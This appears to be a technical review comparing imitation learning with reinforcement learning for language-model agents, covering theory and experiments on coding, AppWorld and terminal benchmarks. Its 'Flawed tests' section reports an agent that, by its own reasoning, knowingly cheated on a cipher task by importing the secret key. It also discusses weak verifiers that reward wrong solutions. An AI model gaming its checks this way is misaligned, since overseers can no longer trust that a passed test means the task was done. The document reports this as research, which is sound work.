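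With enough rounds, DAgger reduces the extra cost from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε measures errors in situations that the student itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, the length of the task. If the student has deleted a database with no backup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

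In DAgger, the student learns what the expert would have done but gets no reward showing whether its own attempt succeeded. If drift is the main weakness of imitation, the remedy is to train on the student's own attempts, and reinforcement learning is only one way to do that. On-policy distillation, a similar present-day method, uses a teacher model to score the student's own text. Both methods need an expert that can recover from the student's mistakes.

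### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound long served as a reason to distrust imitation on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the extra dependence on length can disappear. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

expert's expected reward − student's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

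Here n is the number of example trajectories, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn. T does not appear in the bound, and doubling the number of examples halves the bound whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

The proof works with whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until the student first chooses a different action from the expert, both have seen exactly the same things, so the probability that they ever differ is the same whether it is measured on the student's trajectories or the expert's. The student loses nothing if they never differ and at most R if they do, however badly it acts afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning controls this probability directly, because the log probabilities it sums equal the log probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct, but it takes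 the error per step as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how many examples the student needs.

Three conditions have to hold. The total reward must have a fixed range, as it does when a task earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to length. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. A student with separate parameters for each step has far more to learn, and its loss again grows quadratically if every step also earns a reward. Finally, Π must contain the expert's policy, a condition called realizability.

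Language models used as teachers usually choose their actions partly at random, which weakens the guarantee. The gap may then shrink only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. For pass-or-fail tasks, the gap still does not depend on the task's length. Foster and colleagues also proved that letting the student consult the expert during its own attempts cannot improve these guarantees for every class of policies without further assumptions. They constructed special cases where it helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but the student can learn to correct its own mistake at the second step.

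In their experiments, the gap between student and expert did not grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) raises a similar concern about command-line agents. It proves that supervising more steps of each trajectory can increase the complexity of what the student has to learn but never reduce it, and it gives conditions under which supervising fewer steps produces a better guarantee.

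Realizability is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares cases where it holds with cases where it fails. The team trained small models with GRPO on number puzzles and mathematics problems, then had copies of each starting model imitate its trained version. The student could certainly represent this expert, because both were the same network with different weights. Plain supervised fine-tuning matched the expert and needed far fewer samples than reinforcement learning had. In another test, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the school mathematics problems used, and the student fell well short of it.

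Reinforcement learning had produced the expert in the successful case, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation could have found the skill by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that imitation can fail on a task with only one step, where errors cannot build up. Suppose the expert uses a longer method, which the student could manage, in only one attempt out of C, and otherwise uses a shortcut that the student cannot carry out. In the worst case, the student then needs on the order of C times as many examples. The student's own attempts can be better training data because they are more likely to include methods it can carry out.

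In all these results, the goal is to match the expert. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, points out that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator. Discarding the demonstrator's failures raises this limit somewhat. If a demonstrator passes half the time on every task, the remaining examples are, in effect, from one that always passes. But the developer needs a verifier to identify the failures, so this method already uses a reward.

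### When checking is easier than doing

It is less obvious why a reward should help when it is learned from a fixed dataset. In training from human preferences, the reward model contains no information beyond the original comparisons, and the language model's practice attempts add no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward model first has no advantage over training the policy directly on the comparisons. Both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

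Their experiments, however, favoured using a reward model. They trained models to write summaries, either directly on pairs of better and worse summaries or with a reward model trained on the same pairs. With the reward model, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both versions used the same starting model and optimisation method. The reward-model version did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, across a range of dataset sizes.

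Swamy and colleagues explain this with a gap between generation and verification. It is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to produce one, which requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. A limited dataset may be enough to learn a simple checker but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple checker, while direct training searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy.

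They tested the explanation by making summaries about as easy to write as to judge. In one test the summaries had only two words, and practice improved results by about one point at most. In another, they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text. Checking a summary this way requires the reference text, and anyone who has that text can copy it, so practice brought no improvement. In the original task, nearly tripling the number of practice prompts had barely helped, which suggests that extra practice alone was not the source of the advantage.

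The explanation holds only if the checker is simpler than the policy and the network needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions. With unlimited data the advantage should vanish, because the examples would determine the right action in every situation. Swamy and colleagues call reinforcement learning the most convenient known way to narrow the search, without claiming that it is necessary. They add that one could in theory compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling any attempts.

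They expect a larger advantage for agents, whose tasks need more planning, but they tested only summarisation. The argument that practice adds no information does not apply to coding agents. Unlike the summarisers, these agents can run a test suite on a new attempt, which can reveal a fact about the code that no dataset contained.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue for rewards without assuming that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They compare a learner that receives n correct solutions from an expert with one that receives n scored attempts by the starting model. Each attempt may use up to T tokens and earns one point only for each token after it reaches the correct answer, so faster solutions score higher.

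In the worst case, the imitator falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to T/√n. For a simple method that uses the scores, the shortfall is at most proportional to T/n. If T and n are both 10,000, then ignoring constants, the imitator falls short by 100 points out of a possible 10,000, and the method that uses the scores falls short by at most 1.

The imitator does badly when correct solutions vary widely in length, because it has to copy the long ones as faithfully as the short ones. When solutions varied little in the experiments, supervised fine-tuning beat the verifier-based method, which uses scores. The guarantee for the verifier-based method holds only if the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions well above its own average. The theory also covers only experts that behave much like the starting model, so it leaves out much stronger teachers.

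Much of the result depends on rewarding speed. If the reward were pass or fail and the expert always passed, the expert's reward would have no variance, and Foster and colleagues' bound would give the imitator the faster rate too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Setlur and colleagues also count search as a verifier-based method. They used reinforcement learning on a small artificial puzzle, where its lead over imitation grew with the token limit. On mathematics problems, they instead had the model write several solutions and a trained verifier pick one. This was about eight times more token-efficient than supervised fine-tuning, without any reinforcement learning. In their proof, too, the scored attempts come from the original model, not the version being trained. The theorem therefore supports using a reward, but provides little evidence about whether the attempts must be on-policy.

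### What exploration adds and removes

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to exploration. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where points are situations and links are valid moves. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, each arrangement is a point and each move of a block is a link. The model trains on paths for about a fifth of the possible pairs of start and goal, then must find paths for other pairs.

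Theoretical work shows that supervised fine-tuning leads the model to reproduce the frequencies in its training examples. For a given goal and current position, the best probability for each next move is the share of matching examples in which that move came next. If no example has that combination of goal and position, every prediction meets the training objective equally well. Even if the examples include a path from A to B and another from B to C, nothing in this objective makes the model join them to get from A to C.

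They then prove that the policy-gradient loss equals the supervised loss on the correct paths the model has just generated, provided that the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training this way is the same as online rejection fine-tuning, so its advantage over ordinary imitation has to come from the data, since an improving model finds correct paths that the original examples lacked. In their experiments, more supervised training on the fixed examples lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy-gradient training raised it. This supports training on fresh attempts filtered by a verifier, but it gives no reason to think penalizing failures is essential.

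Practice also reduced the variety of the model's solutions. Suppose two routes are equally good and the model takes each half the time. If it happens to take the left route more often in one batch, training reinforces what it sampled and makes that route more likely in the next. Both routes earn the same reward, so nothing restores the balance. Wang and colleagues proved that the distance from an even spread does not shrink on average, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. In their experiments, variety kept falling after accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, until the model produced only one route per pair, and accuracy on new pairs then declined.

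A penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible move, preserved variety when every step was rewarded, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when only the outcome was rewarded. The main experiments used a single-layer transformer, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how strong it is in a large agent.

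Exploration also depends on the starting model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies simplified language models in which only the last layer learns and every prompt has one correct response. If the starting model produces that response with probability α, the number of scored attempts required grows in proportion to 1/α. A model that guesses among ten options at each of 20 steps has an α of 1 in 10²⁰, which puts the required number of attempts out of reach. With a reward after each step, that number grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of options, here 200, leaving aside other factors. Most real tasks have many correct solutions, so the starting model is more likely to produce one of them.

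### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the chance of a pass is p, the average information is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It is zero at 0% or 100%, because the result is certain in advance. The eight attempts at the Django bug, with a pass rate of 25%, would supply about 6.5 bits in total, although each might run to thousands of tokens. Error messages and file contents carry much more information, but developers mask them, so they affect training only through the actions the model takes after reading them.

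An example trajectory provides a training signal at every token. If the model's average surprisal is 0.3 bits per token, a 10,000-token example contains 3,000 bits of information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that most of the information in training data is noise, and that a demonstration has no label showing which details matter for the task. A reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns success. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that counting tokens also overstates the value of dense supervision, because different tokens can produce nearly the same update and some updates reflect quirks of a single trajectory.

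These differences favour imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Examples can quickly teach a model the format of a tool call and the usual order of work, which would take a long time to learn from one-bit rewards. If imitation raises the pass rate from 1% to 25%, the result of each later attempt also provides about ten times as much information. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed supervised fine-tuning before its attempts were well formed enough to be graded for reinforcement learning. Once the model has learned the common patterns, further examples may mostly teach details of wording, while the reward still distinguishes a correct fix from a plausible but wrong one.

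### Whether any of this amounts to necessity

The case for on-policy data rests mainly on Ross and Bagnell's account of drift, Zhang and colleagues' result about experts that the student cannot represent, and Wang and colleagues' analysis of exploration. Only the analysis of exploration requires a reward. Foster and colleagues limit this case by showing that fixed examples can be enough when the student can represent the expert. Swamy and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues argue for using a reward, but both find that its advantage depends on properties of the task or the starting model.

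Some works go further and claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, bases this claim on a verifier being relatively easy to learn. That overstates the advantage, which should vanish with enough data and might also come from search with a verifier.

*InftyThink+* (2026) presents a method for training models to reason in stages, with summaries between them. It proves that the supervised objective does not depend on whether the final answer is correct, and concludes that supervised learning does not optimise the summaries for correctness. This is a fair objection to copying summaries that another model wrote under fixed rules. But supervised learning can still produce a model that writes correct summaries if the examples are good enough, since a perfect copy of an ideal summariser would write ideal summaries too.

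The same reasoning applies to any agent trained with reinforcement learning. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, a second copy of the starting model would come close to matching the agent by imitating enough of its recorded successes, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. So none of these theorems shows that an agent's own weights must be trained with reinforcement learning.

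The developer still has to obtain the first good trajectories. If neither people nor a stronger model can supply them, improvement depends on a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. This is a strong argument for a verifier, but the developer could use one for rejection fine-tuning or search as well as for reinforcement learning.

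## Experiments that compare the methods on coding and tool-use tasks

The theoretical results don't show how large reinforcement learning's advantage is. Several research groups have measured it by training copies of one language model with different methods and testing them on the same tasks. But they seldom gave the methods equal data or computing power, so the set-ups matter as much as the scores when comparing the methods.

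### Two ways to learn from the same bug fixes

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Meta, reports an early comparison of this kind. The team started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and collected GitHub code changes that fixed a reported bug, excluding every repository that SWE-bench uses. During reinforcement learning, the model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote an edit. An edit in the wrong format earned −1. Any other edit earned a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the developer's own fix, so training did not require running any code. The team trained with GRPO for 1,600 steps, using groups of 16 attempts and making about 819,000 attempts in total.

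For the supervised version, the same Llama model wrote chains of reasoning and edits for the same set of GitHub changes. The team filtered this output using the developers' fixes and mixed in Meta's general coding and conversation data to preserve the model's other abilities.

In a test on SWE-bench Verified that supplied the right files and allowed a single edit, the starting model fixed 5.4% of the bugs, the supervised version 29.6% and the reinforcement-trained version 34.8%. Supervised training alone therefore produced 24 of the 29 points of improvement. Much of that gain probably came from better formatting, because the starting model produced a valid edit only 12% of the time and both trained versions did so about 96% of the time. The reinforcement-trained version's lead of 5.2 points over the supervised one is 26 problems out of 500. Each score has a sampling error of about two points,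 so the lead is only suggestive.

The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the reward. When Wei and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match with the developer's fix, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 29.0%, slightly below the supervised version. Exact matches were so rare that the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

Reinforcement learning did less damage to unrelated abilities than supervised training did. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short functions, the starting model scored 76.2%, the supervised version 73.2% and the reinforcement-trained version 79.9%. On the MATH benchmark, the supervised version scored 54.0% and the reinforcement-trained version 73.7%, but most of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. With lenient marking, the scores were 71.7% and 73.7%.

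Each of these models wrote its edit in one go, without running a command or reading a result, so none worked as an agent. Wei and colleagues also report that the full system scored 41.0%, using a fixed pipeline that generated 500 candidate patches for each problem and ranked them with tests. Their comparison is good evidence about code repair, but it doesn't cover the long chains of actions in which errors are supposed to build up.

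### From filtered successes to reinforcement learning

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, mostly at the cloud company Nebius, trained an agent that searched a repository, edited files and ran commands over dozens of steps (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it on 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench, a large collection of GitHub issues with working tests.

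The team began with rejection fine-tuning. The starting model attempted each task ten times, and the team kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9% of the total. They trained the model on these attempts for one pass, masking any action that had caused a formatting error. They then trained it with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, using ten attempts per task. The first stage of reinforcement learning used a context window of 65,000 tokens. The second increased the window to 131,000 tokens and doubled the number of steps allowed.

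| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | At least one success in ten | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The 15-point gain from the first reinforcement stage is the most impressive result. The team checked intermediate versions on 50 of the 500 test problems, which could have influenced their choices, but the same stage also raised scores by 14 and 10 points on the May and June tasks, which played no part in training. The second stage is less convincing. It added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the final model also had twice the context window at test time, and made no clear difference on the newer tasks.

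The comparison favors reinforcement learning, because the model had more than 100 rounds of fresh attempts with that method but learned from only one batch of its own successes in rejection fine-tuning. Golubev and colleagues treated rejection fine-tuning as a warm-up to teach the model to format its commands, and did not repeat it with the improved model. Further rounds of rejection fine-tuning might have recovered some of those 15 points.

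They do report an observation in favour of penalising failures. In attempts that overran the context window, the agent had often become stuck repeating itself. Leaving these attempts out of training, as some developers do to reduce noise, meant the agent was never penalised for looping, and loops could become more frequent. Rejection fine-tuning discards all failed attempts, so it doesn't penalise looping either.

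Developers with access to a stronger model got similar scores by training their own models to imitate it. Golubev and colleagues list SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from a teacher's trajectories and rose from 14.3% to 40.2% on the same benchmark, with fewer than half as many parameters as the Nebius team's model. Two later coding agents, SERA and SWE-Lego, also learned only by imitation. Reinforcement learning let the Nebius team reach this level without a teacher, which suggests that the method is useful but not that it is necessary.

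### Nine ways to train one model on AppWorld

A comparison on AppWorld, the simulated phone and web applications, comes closer to separating the effect of fresh attempts from that of penalties on failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares many methods of training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The paper's own method, LOOP, resembles GRPO. The model attempts each task six times, and LOOP compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other five. LOOP doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it uses each batch of attempts for several updates instead of one. The reward was the fraction of a task's tests that the attempt passed.

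The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Test-Challenge is harder than Test-Normal and includes applications that the model never saw in training.

| Training | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on AppWorld's own solutions | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Expert iteration | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse attempts (DMPO) | 59.0 | 36.3 |
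| Proximal policy optimization with a learned value network | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 59.0 | 42.7 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

LOOP also beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 61.9% and 36.7% with a prompt alone. It did so after training on only 72 tasks.

The worst result in the table is weak evidence about imitation in general. AppWorld's designers wrote its solution programs to prove that each task is possible, and some rely on information the agent would have to look up. In one task, the agent must read a text message to find out which films to list in its reply, but the solution already contains the list. A model that copies such programs learns to skip the search. The model in this experiment eventually memorised the training tasks almost perfectly and failed nearly everything else. Trajectories from a competent agent would have been a much fairer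 baseline.

Chen and colleagues also tested expert iteration, also called online rejection fine-tuning, with the same number of tasks and attempts per round as the reinforcement methods. On Test-Normal, it scored 10 points higher than ordinary rejection fine-tuning and matched GRPO. So for tasks like those in training, most of the benefit came from learning on fresh successes, and GRPO's penalties added no visible improvement.

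On Test-Challenge, however, GRPO led expert iteration by 7 points, or by 10 without the drift penalty. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that expert iteration overfitted the training tasks more. The penalties may have helped the model generalise, but GRPO also gave partial credit to attempts that passed some of the tests, whereas expert iteration kept only perfect ones. GRPO could therefore learn from tasks the model never fully solved.

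LOOP's 13-point lead over expert iteration on both sets is the strongest evidence here for reinforcement learning, but the results depend heavily on details of the method. Restoring the division by the standard deviation cut LOOP's score on Test-Normal from 71.3% to 61.9%, and reinforcement learning with a learned value network did worse than expert iteration. The team chose each method's best version on a separate development set, which is sound practice. But they developed LOOP themselves and presumably spent more effort on it than on the other methods. The five evaluation runs behind each score also used a single trained model, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

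### More attempts and less drift

LOOP's training left out the hardest tasks because including them made results worse. Researchers who saw such results tended to conclude that a pass-or-fail reward gave a small model too little information on long tasks, so they added partial credit, imitation or libraries of stored skills. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the training set-up instead. They used their method, CANOPY, to train the smaller Qwen3-14B on AppWorld's 90 training tasks, with a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

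They call one problem signal starvation, meaning that too few groups contain the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. For a task with success rate p and a group of n attempts, the chance of such a mixture is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 5%, 34% of groups of eight are useful, meaning they contain both successes and failures, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Small groups also make the training signal more erratic. When only one attempt in a group of n succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √(n − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight, against −0.38 for each failure. The update then reinforces only that attempt, which may have succeeded by luck. At a 5% success rate, about 83% of the useful groups of eight have just one success, compared with 40% of the useful groups of 32. CANOPY therefore uses groups of 32 and keeps the hardest tasks.

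The other problem is policy drift. With only 90 tasks, the model practises each one many times, and it can settle into a narrow set of habits and stop exploring. Pu and colleagues use four measures against this:

- A small penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.
- Each batch of attempts is good for one update only, so the model always learns from its current behaviour.
- Every token has equal weight, so that long attempts in which the agent recovers from an error count in full.
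- The reward gives no partial credit, which could draw the model towards half-finished solutions.

With the step and context limits used in training, the model's success rate on Test-Normal rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing more steps and a longer context at test time raised it to 83.2%, averaged over four runs. The single run the team submitted scored 86.9% on Test-Normal and 67.6% on Test-Challenge, and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026.

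They then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained. These are the resulting changes on Test-Normal, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of attempts | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drift | −7.0 |
| No hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Equal weight per attempt instead of per token | −5.4 |
| Partial credit | −1.8 |

These results only weakly support the starvation account. The run with groups of eight made a quarter as many attempts in total, so its lower score may be due to fewer attempts rather than smaller groups. Pu and colleagues say the most important remaining check is a comparison with equal computing power. Using each batch twice also changed several things at once, including the number of updates and the amount of data behind each. Each result also comes from a single training run.

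Some of these conclusions also conflict with the experiments at Apple, where LOOP did best even though it reused its batches, and where the drift penalty slightly lowered GRPO's score. The starting models, group sizes and rewards all differed, so each team's conclusions may be right for its own set-up. No recipe so far seems to work across projects without retuning.

Faulty software mattered as much as any of these choices. If the server running AppWorld crashes, the attempt ends without success, and the algorithm penalises actions that may have been good. Similar runs stalled at about 47% before Pu and colleagues isolated attempts from one another and excluded these crashes, and comparable recipes reached 73% or 74% afterwards. A poor reinforcement learning result may therefore be due to the environment, while supervised training on stored examples avoids this risk.

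CANOPY's results support the claim in its title that learning from outcomes can suffice, at least for tasks with automatic checks, but they don't show that imitation would have failed. The same leaderboard comparison includes ESAT, a supervised agent built on the same Qwen3-14B model. Its developers trained it on a teacher's trajectories for invented tasks with simulated responses, without running AppWorld itself. ESAT averaged 75.2% on Test-Normal and 58.5% on Test-Challenge over eight runs. CANOPY averaged 83.2% and 66.1% over four runs, about eight points higher on both sets. These averages are a fairer comparison than CANOPY's submitted scores. Reinforcement learning did better, but imitation achieved most of the same improvement over the starting model.

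Pu and colleagues applied the same principles to bug fixing, with different settings. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks, excluding every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. They did not train a supervised version for comparison.

### Terminal agents from 2 to 27 billion parameters

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tested one training recipe on models of several sizes. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate thousands of command-line tasks with containers and tests. They then trained the models on these tasks with a variant of GRPO, using groups of 32 attempts per task and rewards based only on outcomes. They scored each model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of version 2.0, and on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of 100 tasks, leaving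 out the few tasks that their system could not run.

| Starting model | Lite: start | Lite: after SFT | Lite: after RL | 2.1: start | 2.1: after SFT | 2.1: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 7.1 | – | 18.2 | 1.9 | – | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 33.6 | – | 54.3 | 15.5 | – | 24.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 49.4 | – | 65.6 | 20.5 | – | 29.6 |
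| Qwen 3.6 27B | 74.2 | – | 77.4 | 43.6 | – | 43.9 |

(SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning; a dash marks a stage that the team skipped.)

For Qwen 3 8B, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the supervised score on Lite but added only 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about as much as the standard error. The supervised stage was also weak. It used 16,500 trajectories from Qwen 3.6 27B, including failed attempts, which made up about half of the data. With an earlier version of the harness, the team had fine-tuned the same model on 327,000 examples, mostly from other projects, and it scored 16.4% on Lite and 7.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Supervised training on more data therefore came close to the result of the smaller supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, although the change of harness makes the comparison rough.

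Imitation lowered Qwen 3.5 9B's Lite score in the earlier harness from 41.9% to 35.5% when the model was trained on the team's own trajectories, and to 31.3% when it was trained on the larger collection. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 barely changed. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the older data came from teachers too weak to improve this model. Weak teachers can't be the whole explanation, because the team's own trajectories came from Qwen 3.6 27B, which is far better at these tasks than the 9B model. The failed attempts among the examples may have contributed to the drop.

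So the team went straight to reinforcement learning with Qwen 3.5, and the 9B model gained 16 points on Lite and 9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reinforcement learning clearly helped here, where the available examples had done harm. But the team didn't compare it with the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. There would have been plenty of these, since the model solved roughly 60% of the tasks it sampled in training at least once. Zhai and colleagues have since compared the methods on matched data.

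The gains partly carried over to harnesses that weren't used in training. On Lite, the 9B model improved by 13.7 points in OpenHands, 12.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 8.2 in Terminus-2, which is between half and 85% of its improvement in the training harness. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Its score on problems from the AIME mathematics contest rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the command line for geometry.

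Training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, and the team needed larger groups, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and more reliable containers to prevent this. Like Pu and colleagues, they found that faults in the surrounding software could decide the outcome, here whether a run collapsed at step 300 or progressed steadily to step 1,000.

Because of these collapses, Ivison and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps and reported whichever version scored highest on Lite. This inflates the Lite scores, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of two points, picking the highest would add about 2.3 points on average. That is much smaller than the 9B model's 16-point gain, but it could account for most of the 27B model's 3.2-point gain. They did not use Terminal-Bench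 2.1 to choose the version, and the 27B model gained 0.3 points on it, well within the noise.

### Flawed tests

A verifier that accepts wrong solutions trains the model to produce them. Ivison and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Sol to audit their original 14,601 tasks. The audit flagged 76.4% as having verifiers too weak to enforce the correct solution. A weak test might check that an output file exists, for example, but not what it contains. Another 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer in files the agent could read, and only 7.7% had no problem. The team then used the same model to rewrite the tests or clean up the files where possible, and dropped the tasks that could not be fixed, leaving 13,565.

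Training the 9B model on the flawed tasks had raised its Lite score from 49.4% to 59.8%. With the repaired tasks it reached 65.6%. Reinforcement learning evidently works despite many bad tests, perhaps because most attempts that pass a weak test also solve part of the task, but they reduce the gain. The team didn't audit the tasks again after the repair, so some flaws probably remain.

The agent trained with the repaired tests still cheated in one evaluation task, where it had to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher. It imported the key from the program instead. In its reasoning it described this as cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway and scored zero.

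Yao, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, audited an earlier version of the same collection. They found problems in more than 60% of the tasks, fewer than GPT 5.6 Sol had flagged, so the rate depends on the judge. They discarded the flawed tasks and any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left less than 30% of the collection. With reinforcement learning, models from 2 to 27 billion parameters then gained on average about twice as much on Lite and 30% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A penalty for repetitive loops, which they also added, may explain part of this improvement. Still, both teams got better results from better tests, and a fair trial of reinforcement learning needs tests that reward the right behaviour.

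Ivison and colleagues also tried the recipe without a stronger model to write the tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B invented, audited and repaired 3,100 tasks, and training on them raised its scores to 62.0% on Lite and 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, most of the way to the results with the full collection. They suggest that setting a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. The experiment may be their most important evidence on whether reinforcement learning is necessary in practice, because the model improved without a teacher for either the tasks or the solutions. Again, though, they did not try rejection fine-tuning on the same tasks.

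### What the starting models had already learned

All of these experiments began with models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes reinforcement learning for agents, and the company presents Qwen3.5 as a step towards "native multimodal agents". When a team reports that it used reinforcement learning without imitation, it is describing only the training it did itself. The model may have already learned from Alibaba's examples how to call tools and recover from errors.

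This history could also explain some of the differences between models. Ivison and colleagues say the 27B model gained little because Qwen 3.6 was already so good. If Alibaba had already trained it on similar tasks, it would have had less to learn from the same method. Imitation made Qwen 3.5 9B worse, perhaps because copying another agent's trajectories overwrote habits it had learned through earlier reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues conclude that weaker models need a lot of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, while stronger ones can do without it. If so, how useful imitation appears in an experiment depends largely on how much of it the model's maker has already done.

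## What reinforcement learning changes in an agent's behaviour

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that an agent solves tasks it could never solve before, or that it succeeds more often at tasks it already solved sometimes. The difference affects whether reinforcement learning is necessary. If a model already produces good attempts occasionally, a developer could fine-tune it on those attempts, or run it many times and keep the best result. These alternatives are much less useful if the starting model lacks the ability.

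### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers usually try to tell these explanations apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a task with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves task A in 10% of attempts and task B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per task, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

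In practice, researchers run n attempts, count c successes and calculate how many of the possible groups of k attempts contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of eight attempts at a Django bug pass, 55 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts include at least one pass, so pass@4 is about 79%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. They used mathematics, programming and visual problems that each need a single written answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than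 its trained version at 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems at several stages:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
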